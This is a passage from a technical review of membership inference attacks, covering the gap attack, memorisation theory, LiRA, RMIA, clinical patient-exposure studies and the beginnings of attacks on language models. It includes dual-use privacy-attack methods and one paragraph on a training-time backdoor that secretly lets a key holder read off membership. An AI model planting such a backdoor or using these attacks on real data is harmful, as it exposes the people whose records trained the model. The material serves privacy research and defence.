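The loss that networks usually minimise in training has no maximum, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. For models that predict a number instead of a class, Yeom and colleagues proved a similar result by assuming that errors follow a normal distribution. Suppose errors on new records have twice the standard deviation of errors on training records. The attacker then does best by calling a record a member if its error is smaller than about 1.36 times the training standard deviation. This rule finds 82.6%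 of members and wrongly flags 50.3% of non-members, for an advantage of 0.32. The team tested the formula with linear models and decision trees on real data, including records of 4,819 patients who took the blood thinner warfarin. The measured advantage agreed with the formula when the attacker knew both standard deviations.

### What the confidence values added in 2017

The gap attack provides a baseline for the shadow-model attack, which also used the confidence values. It calls a share of members equal to the training accuracy "member", and a share of non-members equal to the test accuracy. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its precision is therefore

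training accuracy / (training accuracy + test accuracy)

The 2017 paper on shadow models did not report this baseline, but it is easy to calculate from the two accuracies the paper published for each Google-trained model.

| Dataset | Classes | Gap attack precision (calculated) | Shadow-model attack precision (published) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 0.502 | 0.503 | 0.001 |
| Purchases | 2 | 0.504 | 0.505 | 0.001 |
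| MNIST | 10 | 0.515 | 0.517 | 0.002 |
| Purchases | 10 | 0.536 | 0.550 | 0.014 |
| Purchases | 20 | 0.561 | 0.590 | 0.029 |
| Locations | 30 | 0.598 | 0.678 | 0.080 |
| Texas hospital stays | 100 | 0.564 | 0.657 | 0.093 |
| Purchases | 50 | 0.591 | 0.860 | 0.269 |
| Purchases | 100 | 0.603 | 0.935 | 0.332 |

Shadow models and confidence values added almost nothing to the gap attack on models with ten classes or fewer, but they made a great difference on the purchase models with 50 and 100 classes. Against the 100-class model, both attacks found more than 99% of the members, but the gap attack wrongly flagged 66% of the non-members, while the shadow-model attack wrongly flagged only about 7%.

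Models with similarly large gaps between training and test accuracy can differ in how much their confidence values reveal about membership. The location model and the 100-class purchase model had gaps of 33 and 34 points, so the gap attack does about equally well against both. Using the confidence values raised precision over the gap attack by 0.080 for the location model and 0.332 for the purchase model. The models differed in both data and number of classes, so the comparison does not show which was responsible.

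When a purchase model returned only a label, the shadow-model attack had a precision of 0.60, the same as the gap attack gives. On hospital stays its precision was 0.67, slightly above the gap attack's maximum of 0.65 at that model's test accuracy, perhaps because the model's wrong labels provided a little extra information.

An attacker who sees confidence values may not need shadow models to use them. Yeom and colleagues tried an attack that sends the model one query and compares the loss on the record with the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. Its precision was 0.694 on CIFAR-10 and 0.874 on CIFAR-100. The shadow-model attack had achieved 0.72 to 0.74 on CIFAR-10 and more than 0.99 on CIFAR-100, but it required training a hundred models for each dataset.

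### Leakage without overfitting

The theorem sets a minimum for leakage but no maximum. If a model has no generalisation gap, the gap attack fails, but a different attack might work. In an extreme case, a training procedure could store a copy of the data inside the model without changing any of its predictions.

Yeom and colleagues constructed a less obvious example, in which a saboteur tampers with the training software so that it secretly trains the model to give additional responses. These reveal membership to anyone who has a matching key. On ordinary inputs, the model behaves almost as it would have without the tampering. The team proved that, under fairly mild conditions, this tampering barely increases overfitting but gives the key holder almost the maximum possible advantage.

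A network needs spare capacity to store this information and still perform its task. Yeom and colleagues drew on the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues, which suggested that networks with many more parameters than training examples can memorise a dataset even though they generalise well. Yeom's team then tampered with the training of convolutional networks. On MNIST, the larger networks had a generalisation gap of less than two percentage points, yet the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9. Test accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100.

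The construction rules out any general proof that a model is safe because its generalisation gap is small. It is not evidence that honestly trained models leak without overfitting, because it requires someone to sabotage the training. Differential privacy does support a proof of safety, because it limits the advantage of every attack.

### When accuracy depends on memorising

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) analyses the possible drawbacks of preventing memorisation to reduce leakage. One of its simpler results confirms that, in expectation, the average memorisation score in a training set almost equals the generalisation gap, and therefore the advantage of the gap attack.

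The main theorem concerns data with a long tail, in which a few kinds of example are common and many are rare. Photographs of birds, for instance, fall into subgroups by species, angle and surroundings, and some of these subgroups will appear only once in a training set of *n* examples. Feldman calls the only example from a subgroup a singleton.

Memorising a singleton's label is worthwhile if its subgroup makes up about 1/*n* of the population, because the same subgroup is reasonably likely to appear again, but almost useless if the subgroup is far rarer. A single example does not show which kind of subgroup it came from, so an algorithm has to memorise both kinds to get the benefit of the first.

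In the basic version of the theorem, each subgroup has one correct label, and all the training labels are correct. The algorithm may know how frequencies are spread overall, but not which subgroup has which frequency, and the labels give no clue. Averaged over all problems of this kind, the error of any algorithm satisfies

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the algorithm gets wrong)

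where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subgroup. The chance that a subgroup appears exactly once among *n* examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subgroups that appear exactly once. The inequality follows because an algorithm that mislabels a singleton, the only example from its subgroup, will also mislabel the next example from that subgroup, which comes up with probability τ₁ on average. The best algorithm labels every singleton correctly, because the correct label is in the data.

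Suppose three-quarters of the clinic's patients have common conditions that appear many times among its 8,000 training photographs. The rest are split evenly between two sorts of rare condition:

| Condition | Number of conditions | Frequency of each | Expected singletons | Accuracy lost by getting them all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon | 1,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 368 | 4.6 points |
| Extremely rare | 100,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 990 | 0.1 points |

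The training set has about 1,358 singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.28/*n*. A network that guessed among the three labels for these cases would be wrong on two-thirds of them and lose about 3.1 points of accuracy. To avoid this loss, it has to memorise all 1,358 labels, because it can't distinguish the 990 patients whose labels add almost nothing to its accuracy from the rest.

Without the uncommon conditions in the example, the network could ignore every singleton and lose only about a tenth of a point. Feldman proved this in general: when no subgroups have frequencies around 1/*n*, not memorising singletons adds negligible error, even if there are many of them. A long tail therefore makes memorisation important only if a substantial share of the population belongs to subgroups that would typically appear about once in the training set.

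For a more realistic tail, Feldman used the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent as the first, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups, 50,000 examples and ten classes, about 17% of the examples are singletons. The lowest possible error is about 15%, and an algorithm that doesn't fit the singletons has an error about seven percentage points higher.

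### From the simple model to real training

The inequality is about fitting labels, and an algorithm can fit a label without memorising it if the label can be predicted from the other examples. The conclusion about memorisation therefore requires the further assumption that the labels of many singletons are hard to predict in this way.

Photographs also never repeat exactly, so fitting one is useful only if it changes the model's predictions for similar ones. Feldman calls this effect coupling, and extended the theorem by multiplying the penalty for each singleton by the coupling's strength. Feldman proved that some linear classifiers have strong coupling when subgroups are sufficiently distinct, and argued that neural networks probably do too. Another extension allows for wrong labels. As long as a singleton's given label is more likely to be right than any other label, the best algorithm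 still fits it, so accuracy may require memorising some wrong labels.

Limiting memorisation can also reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. In one of Feldman's calculations, a dataset has 50,000 records from a large group and 10,000 from a smaller one, and each group has 5,000 subgroups. Capping every memorisation score at 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points for the large group and about 3.5 for the smaller one. The smaller group loses more accuracy because more of its subgroups have only a few examples.

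Arpit and colleagues found that some regularisers prevented networks from fitting random labels while hardly affecting accuracy on real data. This does not show that memorisation is unnecessary. Feldman pointed out that nearly all of these networks still fitted their real training labels almost perfectly, though their test accuracy was at most 78%. They must therefore have memorised many real labels.

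The theorem also helps to explain why classical generalisation bounds are a poor guide to how much a network should memorise. A bound that ignores subgroup frequencies must hold even when every singleton is extremely rare, and memorising such singletons brings no benefit. Choosing the amount of memorisation that gives the best bound would therefore mean fitting no singletons.

### Memorising whole records

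Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved that an accurate model may have to retain nearly everything in a record as well as its label, including details irrelevant to the task.

One of their problems resembles diagnosing a disease from records of 1,000 yes/no entries. In every patient with the disease, the same 100 entries have the same values, and the other 900 are random. If the training data has only one such patient, the model can't determine which 100 entries matter, but it can still identify the next patient by comparing all 1,000. Two patients with the disease will agree on about 550 entries, and two unrelated patients on about 500, a difference of about 3.2 standard deviations. If the model stores only 500 of the first patient's entries, the difference falls to about 2.2 standard deviations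 and the model makes more mistakes. To be as accurate as possible, it has to store the whole record, although 90% of the entries are irrelevant.

Brown and colleagues measured memorisation by how much a model reveals about its training data to someone who already knows everything about the population, so general knowledge about the disease does not count. For *n* records of *d* entries each, they proved that every nearly optimal algorithm must retain an amount of this information proportional to *nd*, whatever type of model it uses. For a problem that resembles predicting the next symbol in a text, they proved that the model must retain a large subset of the training records almost completely. For the diagnosis-like problem, this stronger claim depends on an unproved conjecture.

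The theorem shows that the model contains the information, but not that an attacker can extract it efficiently. The team recovered singletons from logistic regression models and neural networks by querying them, but only with artificial data generated to match the theory. They also assumed that knowing about one subgroup gives the algorithm no information about the others, which they called "a significant simplification" for language or images. They expected weaker versions of their results to hold without this assumption.

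In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object that this proof assumes extreme data, dominated by subgroups with only one example. They doubt that it applies to typical datasets, where most subgroups have several.

In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) answered part of this objection by calculating how the requirement changes as a subgroup gains examples. In the problem that Brown and colleagues studied, the minimum amount of memorised information with *k* examples is roughly proportional to *d*/2²ᵏ, so each additional example cuts it by a factor of about four. This makes sense because the entries that matter are the ones that stay the same from patient to patient. For normally distributed measurements, the requirement falls much more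 slowly, in proportion to *d*/*k*. Collecting more examples of rare cases therefore reduces the need to memorise any of them.

### Combining features seen once

In Feldman's theorem, memorising an example helps only with other examples from the same subgroup. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) finds that the benefit can be wider in linear models whose inputs combine a few features, some common and some very rare. Under the paper's assumptions, a model that fits its training data can learn certain features correctly from a single appearance, and then predict well on inputs that combine several of them, even if no training example did. The expected squared error grows with the number of such features and the noise in the training labels.

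They observed the same effect in neural networks trained to add up three handwritten digits. The training data also contained characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwriting from many alphabets, and each character appeared exactly once. Some of the networks could handle new inputs containing two of these characters, but only if they had memorised the training data. Networks with strong weight decay did much worse. So did networks that processed the three images as one large picture instead of separately, which suggests that memorisation is not enough without a suitable architecture.

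These results show that memorising a rare record can be more useful than Feldman's calculation implies, but they do not prove that every accurate algorithm must memorise such records.

### Whether real data fits the assumptions

There is some evidence that it does. Feldman and Zhang found that removing highly memorised images from ImageNet lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random, as the theory predicts. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and Li and colleagues count its results as support. Becker and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Suppressing memorisation improved accuracy on ImageNet but reduced it on CIFAR-100. They hypothesise that memorisation helps when the training data contains too few examples of some parts of the population.

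Memorisation can also do harm that the theorem does not cover. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, studied networks that learn a misleading shortcut and memorise the exceptions to it. Suppose most of the clinic's melanoma photographs include a ruler. A network could learn to look for rulers, memorise the few melanomas photographed without one, and reach a training loss of zero. The loss would then provide no further signal for learning what a melanoma looks like. Feldman's basic model does not include a better pattern that the network could fail to learn.

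Li and colleagues also criticise the theory for treating unusual but valid examples and errors as indistinguishable. An algorithm given one photograph and its label may be unable to tell them apart, but a dermatologist who checks the photograph often could. Prior knowledge also weakens the case for memorisation. The theorem requires labels that the rest of the data cannot predict, but a network that has already learned about skin disease from public images may be able to diagnose a rare case without memorising the one patient in the clinic's data who had it.

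## Attacks calibrated to individual records

Feldman's theory predicts that models will memorise unusual records more than typical ones. The 2017 attacks were badly suited to finding these unusual records because they applied one standard to every record, or to every record in a class. Suppose the clinic's network gives a confidence of 0.998 to a textbook mole it has never seen, and only 0.97 to an odd-looking melanoma from its training set. With a single threshold, an attacker cannot identify the melanoma as a member without also calling the mole one.

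Carlini and colleagues measured how much these easy non-members matter. They trained a network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images to 92% test accuracy and attacked it with a single threshold on the loss. The attack classified membership correctly 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest losses, none were members. An attacker could use this method to establish that certain images were not in the training data, but not that any particular image was.

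Yunhui Long and colleagues had found a partial solution in 2018. They attacked models that generalised well, targeting only records with few close neighbours in the model's internal representation of the data. For each record, they used models trained without it to estimate how likely the observed loss would be for a non-member. Carlini and colleagues later ran a version of this attack on the most isolated 10% of images in CIFAR-10. Its accuracy across all images was only 53.5%, because it made no confident predictions about the other 90%, but its confident predictions were far more reliable than those of the single-threshold attack.

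### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini's team extended this idea to every record in the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. The attacker compares the target model's answer on a record with the answers that other models give on the same record:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. Query each reference model with the record and note its confidence *p* in the true label.
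3. Rescale each confidence to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
4. Fit one normal curve to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the values from models trained without it.
5. Query the target model, rescale its confidence, and divide the height of the "with" curve at that value by the height of the "without" curve.

The rescaling is needed because confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, where a normal curve fits badly. It turns confidences of 0.99 and 0.999, which are almost the same, into 4.6 and 6.9. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, a test based on the ratio in the last step catches the most members for any false-positive rate, provided that the two curves are right.

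Suppose all the curves have a variance of 1, and the two photographs from the clinic give these values:

| | Odd-looking melanoma | Textbook mole |
|---|---|---|
| Mean for models trained with it | 4 (confidence 0.98) | 6 (confidence 0.998) |
| Mean for models trained without it | 1 (confidence 0.73) | 5.8 (confidence 0.997) |
| Target model's value | 3.5 (confidence 0.97) | 6 (confidence 0.998) |
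| Likelihood ratio | about 20 | about 1.02 |

The height of each curve is proportional to exp(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance from its mean. For the melanoma, the ratio is exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(−2.5²/2) = exp(3), or about 20. For the mole, it is exp(0) / exp(−0.2²/2) = exp(0.02), or about 1.02. The attacker has strong evidence that the melanoma was in the training data and almost none about the mole, although the network was more confident about the mole. A ratio of 20 raises the attacker's estimate of the probability of membership from 50% to 95%, or from 10% to 69%.

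One set of reference models can serve a whole dataset. Carlini's team trained 256 models on random halves of the data, so that each record was used to train 128 models and left out of the other 128. Each CIFAR model took about six minutes to train, and returns diminished beyond 64 models. But an attacker who receives a new record later would have to train new models that include it. An "offline" version avoids this by using only models trained without the record, and calculating how often a non-member would produce a value at least as high as the target's. In the example, the probability is 0.6% for the melanoma and 42% for the mole.

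### Why the false-positive rate has to be low

Carlini and colleagues also argued that researchers had been measuring attacks in the wrong way. An attack that identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody, but only the first endangers anyone. They therefore proposed judging attacks by their true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Even the 0.1% standard is demanding. The melanoma in the example would not meet it, because a non-member would reach a value of 3.5 about six times in 1,000.

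The table compares four attacks on the same networks, including the team's rerun of the 2017 attack.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loss threshold | 59.4% | 78.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models (the 2017 attack) | 59.6% | 74.5% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
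| Selected outliers (Long's method) | 53.5% | 54.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 82.6% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

LiRA's accuracy was only four to eight percentage points higher than the 2017 attack's, but it confidently identified 28 times as many members on CIFAR-10 and 17 times as many on CIFAR-100. About 99% of the CIFAR-10 records it labelled as members would be members if members and non-members were equally common, but fewer than half would be if there were 99 non-members for every member.

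Most of the improvement came from treating records separately and modelling their confidences well. On CIFAR-10, giving each image its own threshold raised the true-positive rate from 0.0% to 1.7%. Rescaling the confidences and fitting normal curves to them raised it to 5.6%. Querying the target with flipped and shifted copies of the image, which the model might also have seen in training, raised it to 8.4%. The normal curves let the attacker estimate events that occur for only one non-member in 1,000, which 256 models are too few to do without such an assumption.

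The attacker did not need exact knowledge of the target model. The attack worked equally well whether or not the reference models' training data overlapped with the target's, and almost as well when the attacker guessed a similar but incorrect architecture. It did worse when the reference data came from a different source.

Under the new measure, the generalisation gap was a poor predictor of risk. Models with larger gaps were usually more vulnerable, but some models with identical gaps differed in vulnerability by a factor of 100. To see which records were most exposed, the team added 1,000 unusual images to the CIFAR-10 training set. Images from a slightly different source were easier to detect than ordinary ones, and images with deliberately wrong labels were the easiest. This matches the leave-one-out experiments, in which atypical and mislabelled images had the highest memorisation scores.

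### Attacks that need fewer models

Training dozens of reference models takes a lot of computation, both for attackers and for developers who want to check a model before releasing it. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, showed that one or two can be enough. Their attack, RMIA, calculates how much more confident the target model is about a record than an average model would be. It then compares this increase with those for many other records from the same population to see whether it is unusual.

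Suppose the target model's confidence in the melanoma's label is 0.97 and the average model's is 0.85, a ratio of 1.14. For the mole, the two confidences are 0.998 and 0.997, so the ratio is about 1.00. The attacker computes the same ratio for 500 other photographs. If the melanoma's ratio is higher than 480 of these, its score is 480/500, or 0.96. In the simplest version of the attack, an attacker who flags every record scoring at least 0.96 should expect a false-positive rate of about 4%.

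LiRA estimates both a mean and a spread for each record, which requires many reference models. RMIA needs only an average confidence, and it compares the record with others to determine what is unusual. Each of those other records requires only a query, not a training run. The average should reflect models with an even chance of having trained on the record, so if all the attacker's reference models were trained without it, the attack adjusts their average upwards. With a single reference model on CIFAR-100, Zarifzadeh and colleagues reported an AUC at least 25% higher than LiRA's and about ten times as many members identified with no false positives.

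The difference is much smaller when the attacker can train many models. Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, gave both attacks 254 reference models on CIFAR-100. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, LiRA found 11.6% of members and RMIA 12.7%. With only the 127 models trained without the record, LiRA found 2.7% and RMIA 10.8%. The team's own attack, which found 16.8% with all 254 models, combines LiRA's ratio with comparisons to other records. It accounts for how decisive each comparison is, whereas RMIA counts only wins and losses.

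Another improvement uses the links between records. A model's confidence about a photograph is weaker evidence that it trained on that photograph if the attacker already knows that it trained on a near-copy. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, start with the verdicts they are surest of, train new reference models consistent with those verdicts, and then attack the remaining records. On MNIST, this raised LiRA's true-positive rate more than fivefold at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Because attacks are still improving, a model that resists LiRA might not resist later attacks.

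### Individual patients in clinical data

A true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is still an average over records. Knolle, Menten and colleagues measured the risk to each patient separately, using seven clinical datasets, in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, June 2026).

| Dataset | Records | Patients | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | Detect 14 conditions |
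| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | Detect 14 conditions |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Classify breast density |
| FairVision | 28,542 images of the back of the eye | 28,542 | Classify eye disease |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin photographs | Unknown | Classify as benign, malignant or non-neoplastic |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Detect heart conditions |
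| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency-department records | 201,213 | Predict admission to hospital |

For each dataset, the team trained 200 target models, each on a random half of the patients. As in LiRA, they rescaled the confidences for each record and fitted two normal curves, one for models trained with the record and one for the rest. The AUC for a single record then has a simple formula:

AUC = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²) )

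Here μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the two curves, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The formula gives Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.98 for the melanoma in the earlier example and Φ(0.2/√2) ≈ 0.56 for the mole.

Each patient's score was the highest score among their records, since exposing one record exposes the patient. Taking the highest raises scores slightly even when nothing leaks. With 200 models, the standard error of a record's AUC is about 0.04 near chance, so the highest of 18 unrelated estimates would average about 0.57 by chance, which cannot explain scores close to 1.

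In every dataset, a small group of patients was highly vulnerable, some with scores near 1, while the AUC over all records was close to chance. These results are compatible because an attack that always succeeded against one patient in 1,000 and did no better than chance on the others would have an overall AUC of 0.5005. To avoid overfitting, the team used weight decay, applied data augmentation to the image models, and kept the version of each model that did best on unseen data. The models' diagnostic performance was within a few percentage points of published results.

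The attacker does not always need the complete record. For the emergency-department data, the team blanked out everything except 20 basic facts, such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. For the electrocardiograms, it kept only one of the 12 leads. The attack was weaker overall, but some patients still had high scores.

### Larger models and smaller groups

The number of highly exposed patients grew sharply with model size. For the skin photographs, Knolle and colleagues counted patients with an AUC of at least 0.95, treating each photograph as a different patient because the dataset does not identify patients.

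| Model | Image width and height (pixels) | Share with an AUC of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-2, a small convolutional network | 64 | None |
| WRN-40-4, a larger one | 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| ViT-B/16, with larger images | 128 | 1 in 10 |

Leakage rose most when the same type of transformer was given more detailed images, so model size doesn't fully explain the increase. The larger models also used training settings that the team had tuned for the small one, and better settings might have reduced the leakage. Chest X-rays from CheXpert showed a similar trend at a lower level. On the skin photographs, the transformer that exposed the most patients was also much better at diagnosis than the convolutional networks, so a hospital would have a good reason to choose it.

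The team then compared the 1% of records with the highest scores with the whole dataset. Small groups were often over-represented. In the emergency-department data, records from Black patients were 31% more common among the most exposed records than in the whole dataset. Records from patients with Medicaid (public insurance mainly for people on low incomes) were 126% more common, and those from patients with cancer were 18% more common. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, although the models had learned only to classify breast density. Images of extremely dense breasts appeared about 8.5 times as often as expected.

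Group size explains only part of this. Across all the comparisons, the correlation between a group's share of the data and its over-representation was weak to moderate, though still consistent with Feldman's theory about rare subgroups.

Training with differential privacy lowered the scores on the two datasets where the team tried it, electrocardiograms and mammograms, and stronger settings lowered them further. The guarantee covered each record separately, but many patients had several. At the strongest setting (epsilon of 1), a few patients had scores above the maximum that the guarantee allows for one record. Fully protecting such patients would require a guarantee that covers all of a patient's records together.

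### An attack on two public models

An outside attacker would usually have only one finished model to target, so Knolle and colleagues also attacked two chest X-ray models that anyone can download from the TorchXRayVision software library. One was trained on CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, and the other on MIMIC-CXR, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The team used RMIA with a single reference model from the same library, trained on a third X-ray dataset, so they did not have to train any models.

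The test used 25,000 images from each hospital. When the team attacked the CheXpert model, Stanford's images were the members and the other hospital's were the non-members. These roles were reversed for the MIMIC-CXR model. The AUC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model.

These figures may overstate how well the attack detects membership. A model trained at Stanford probably performs better on Stanford's images than on another hospital's, even ones it has never seen, so the attack might have detected which hospital an image came from. The team acknowledged this difference between members and non-members, and pointed out that a real attacker would often face one too. That is true, but the attack might also label a patient a member when Stanford had left their X-ray out of the dataset. Testing the attack on such patients would show how much of the AUC comes from membership.

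### LiRA under less favourable conditions

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, a 2026 paper in the journal *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (PoPETs), researchers at Universitat Rovira i Virgili argue that standard tests exaggerate how well LiRA works. They object that earlier tests used models that were overconfident about their training data, set the attack's threshold with the target's own membership labels, and assumed that half of the candidates were members.

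They began with networks trained as in the original LiRA experiments. They then added stronger regularisation, including more varied data augmentation, dropout and heavier weight decay. In a third version, they also used transfer learning, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

| Training | Test accuracy | Test loss divided by training loss | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
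|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Stronger regularisation | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Regularisation and transfer learning | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

The true-positive rates still depend on a threshold chosen with knowledge of the target's training data. For the precision figures, the attacker chose the threshold using only reference models and aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. With the best-trained models, the threshold often transferred badly, and the actual false-positive rate averaged 0.017%. At that setting, the attack identified only 0.08% of members, or about 20 of the 25,000 in each training set.

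Better training made the models more accurate and much harder to attack. The 20-fold fall in the true-positive rate somewhat overstates the improvement, because it is based on a single version of LiRA. Another version, which assumes the same spread for every record, found 0.8% of members in the best-trained models. An attacker who switched to that version would see the rate fall only 12-fold.

The original CIFAR-10 models' training and test accuracy differed by only six percentage points, but their loss was 71 times higher on test images than on training images. Across 41 training set-ups, this loss ratio correlated strongly with LiRA's success, and the researchers suggest it as a warning sign that takes little computation. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical reason in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, deriving limits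 on the attacker's advantage that rise with a model's overconfidence and fall when the correct answer is inherently hard to predict.

The PoPETs study also tested whether LiRA flags the same records each time, by repeating the whole experiment 12 times on CIFAR-10 and changing only the random seed. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the attack flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12, an overlap of 7.6%. The test was strict, since an image counted as flagged in a run if the attack caught it in just one of the 128 models trained on it. Rankings of all the images by vulnerability were steadier, with an average correlation of 0.83 between two runs, and most images that dropped out of the top 1% stayed close to it. The researchers concluded that LiRA is better for ranking records by risk than for producing a definitive list of exposed ones.

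### How much more data helps

The number of examples in each class also affects the risk. In *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024) studied image models made by adapting a large pre-trained network to a smaller dataset. They first analysed a simplified classifier that stores the average of the *S* training examples in each class and compares new inputs with these averages.

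Adding a record to the training data shifts the model's score for that record by an amount proportional to 1/*S*. The other examples also vary at random from one training set to another, which changes the score by an amount proportional to 1/√*S*. The shift that reveals membership, measured against this random variation, therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√*S*. For a fixed false-positive rate and a large *S*, this gives

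log(TPR − FPR) ≈ −½ log *S* + constant

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Quadrupling the number of examples per class halves the attacker's advantage. The constant is larger for records far from the centre of their class, so unusual records start from a higher risk.

In experiments with real networks, the average risk followed the same kind of rule, but the risk to the single most vulnerable record fell more slowly. Tobaben and colleagues estimated that protecting such records adequately would take an extremely large dataset. They cautioned that the rule may not hold for large networks trained from scratch. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) used a different approach and found the same type of record at risk. In models that were not overfitted, the images and shopping records that remained exposed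 were often outliers in their class, such as noisy or hard-to-classify examples. Several of these researchers also worked on the PoPETs study.

### Where the clinical and PoPETs studies conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies measured different things. Both found that regularised models leak little about the average record. The PoPETs study measured how often an attacker is right to label a record a member when members are scarce. Knolle and colleagues measured how much a particular patient's data changes a model's output, which does not depend on how many other candidate records are members.

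A high AUC for one patient therefore doesn't guarantee a confident conclusion. Suppose a patient's record has an AUC of 0.99, the two curves have equal spreads, and the model's answer is typical for a member. The likelihood ratio is then about 224. The attacker can be 96% sure if one candidate in ten is a member, but only 69% sure if one in a hundred is. An attacker who already suspects that a colleague attended a certain clinic is in a much stronger position than one searching a whole city.

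The unstable lists in the PoPETs study are also consistent with the clinical results. Records near the threshold move on and off such lists by chance. If a patient's score is near 1 across 200 models trained on different samples, almost any of those models would expose the patient.

The studies' results on transfer learning conflict. In the PoPETs study, models that started from a pre-trained network were the hardest to attack. In the clinical study, a pre-trained transformer exposed one in ten people in the skin dataset, far more than the convolutional networks did. The PoPETs researchers adjusted their regularisation for transfer learning and used everyday photographs, which resemble the images in ImageNet. The skin dataset was smaller and more specialised, and the transformer used settings tuned for another network. Any of these differences might explain the conflict, but a hospital cannot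 assume that pre-training will protect its patients' privacy.

The two studies also draw different conclusions about formal protection. The PoPETs researchers write that differential privacy "may become unnecessary" when a model generalises well enough, whereas Knolle's team recommends either differential privacy or strict access control for vulnerable medical models. The clinical results are a serious objection to relying on good generalisation, because those models generalised well and had reassuring averages, yet some patients were still highly exposed. The PoPETs researchers also warn that scarce data or unbalanced classes can make a model leak membership again, and these conditions usually apply to patients with rare diseases.

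## Membership tests and text extraction on large language models

Knolle's team could train 200 copies of each medical model to find out which patients it exposed, but an outsider cannot do that with a large language model. Such a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, can use trillions of tokens, mostly collected from the web. Authors want to know whether a developer used their books, and researchers want to know whether a test's questions were in a model's training data. Both are questions about membership, and the available attacks work poorly for most documents, even though some of the same models can reproduce whole books.

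### Why the 2017 method is hard to carry over

The classifiers in the 2017 experiments were trained on small datasets over many passes. Developers usually pre-train a language model on each text about once, which leaves weaker evidence that the text was in the training data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) attacked models that had made different numbers of passes through their data, and the attacks became steadily more accurate as the number of passes grew.

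Membership is also less clearly defined for large language models. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, over 30% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data appeared somewhere in that data. For code from GitHub, the figure was 77%. A model may therefore have trained on much of a document's wording without having trained on the document itself. When the team replaced a few tokens in training texts, the attacks classified the altered texts as non-members, often more confidently than they did real non-members. But a company whose confidential memo had leaked would still be concerned if the model's copy differed by one word.

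The third difficulty is that few attackers can afford to pre-train even one large model as a reference. Most attacks on language models therefore use only the finished model. The simplest attacks measure its loss on the text, and a popular variant, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Other attacks subtract an existing model's loss on the same text, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.

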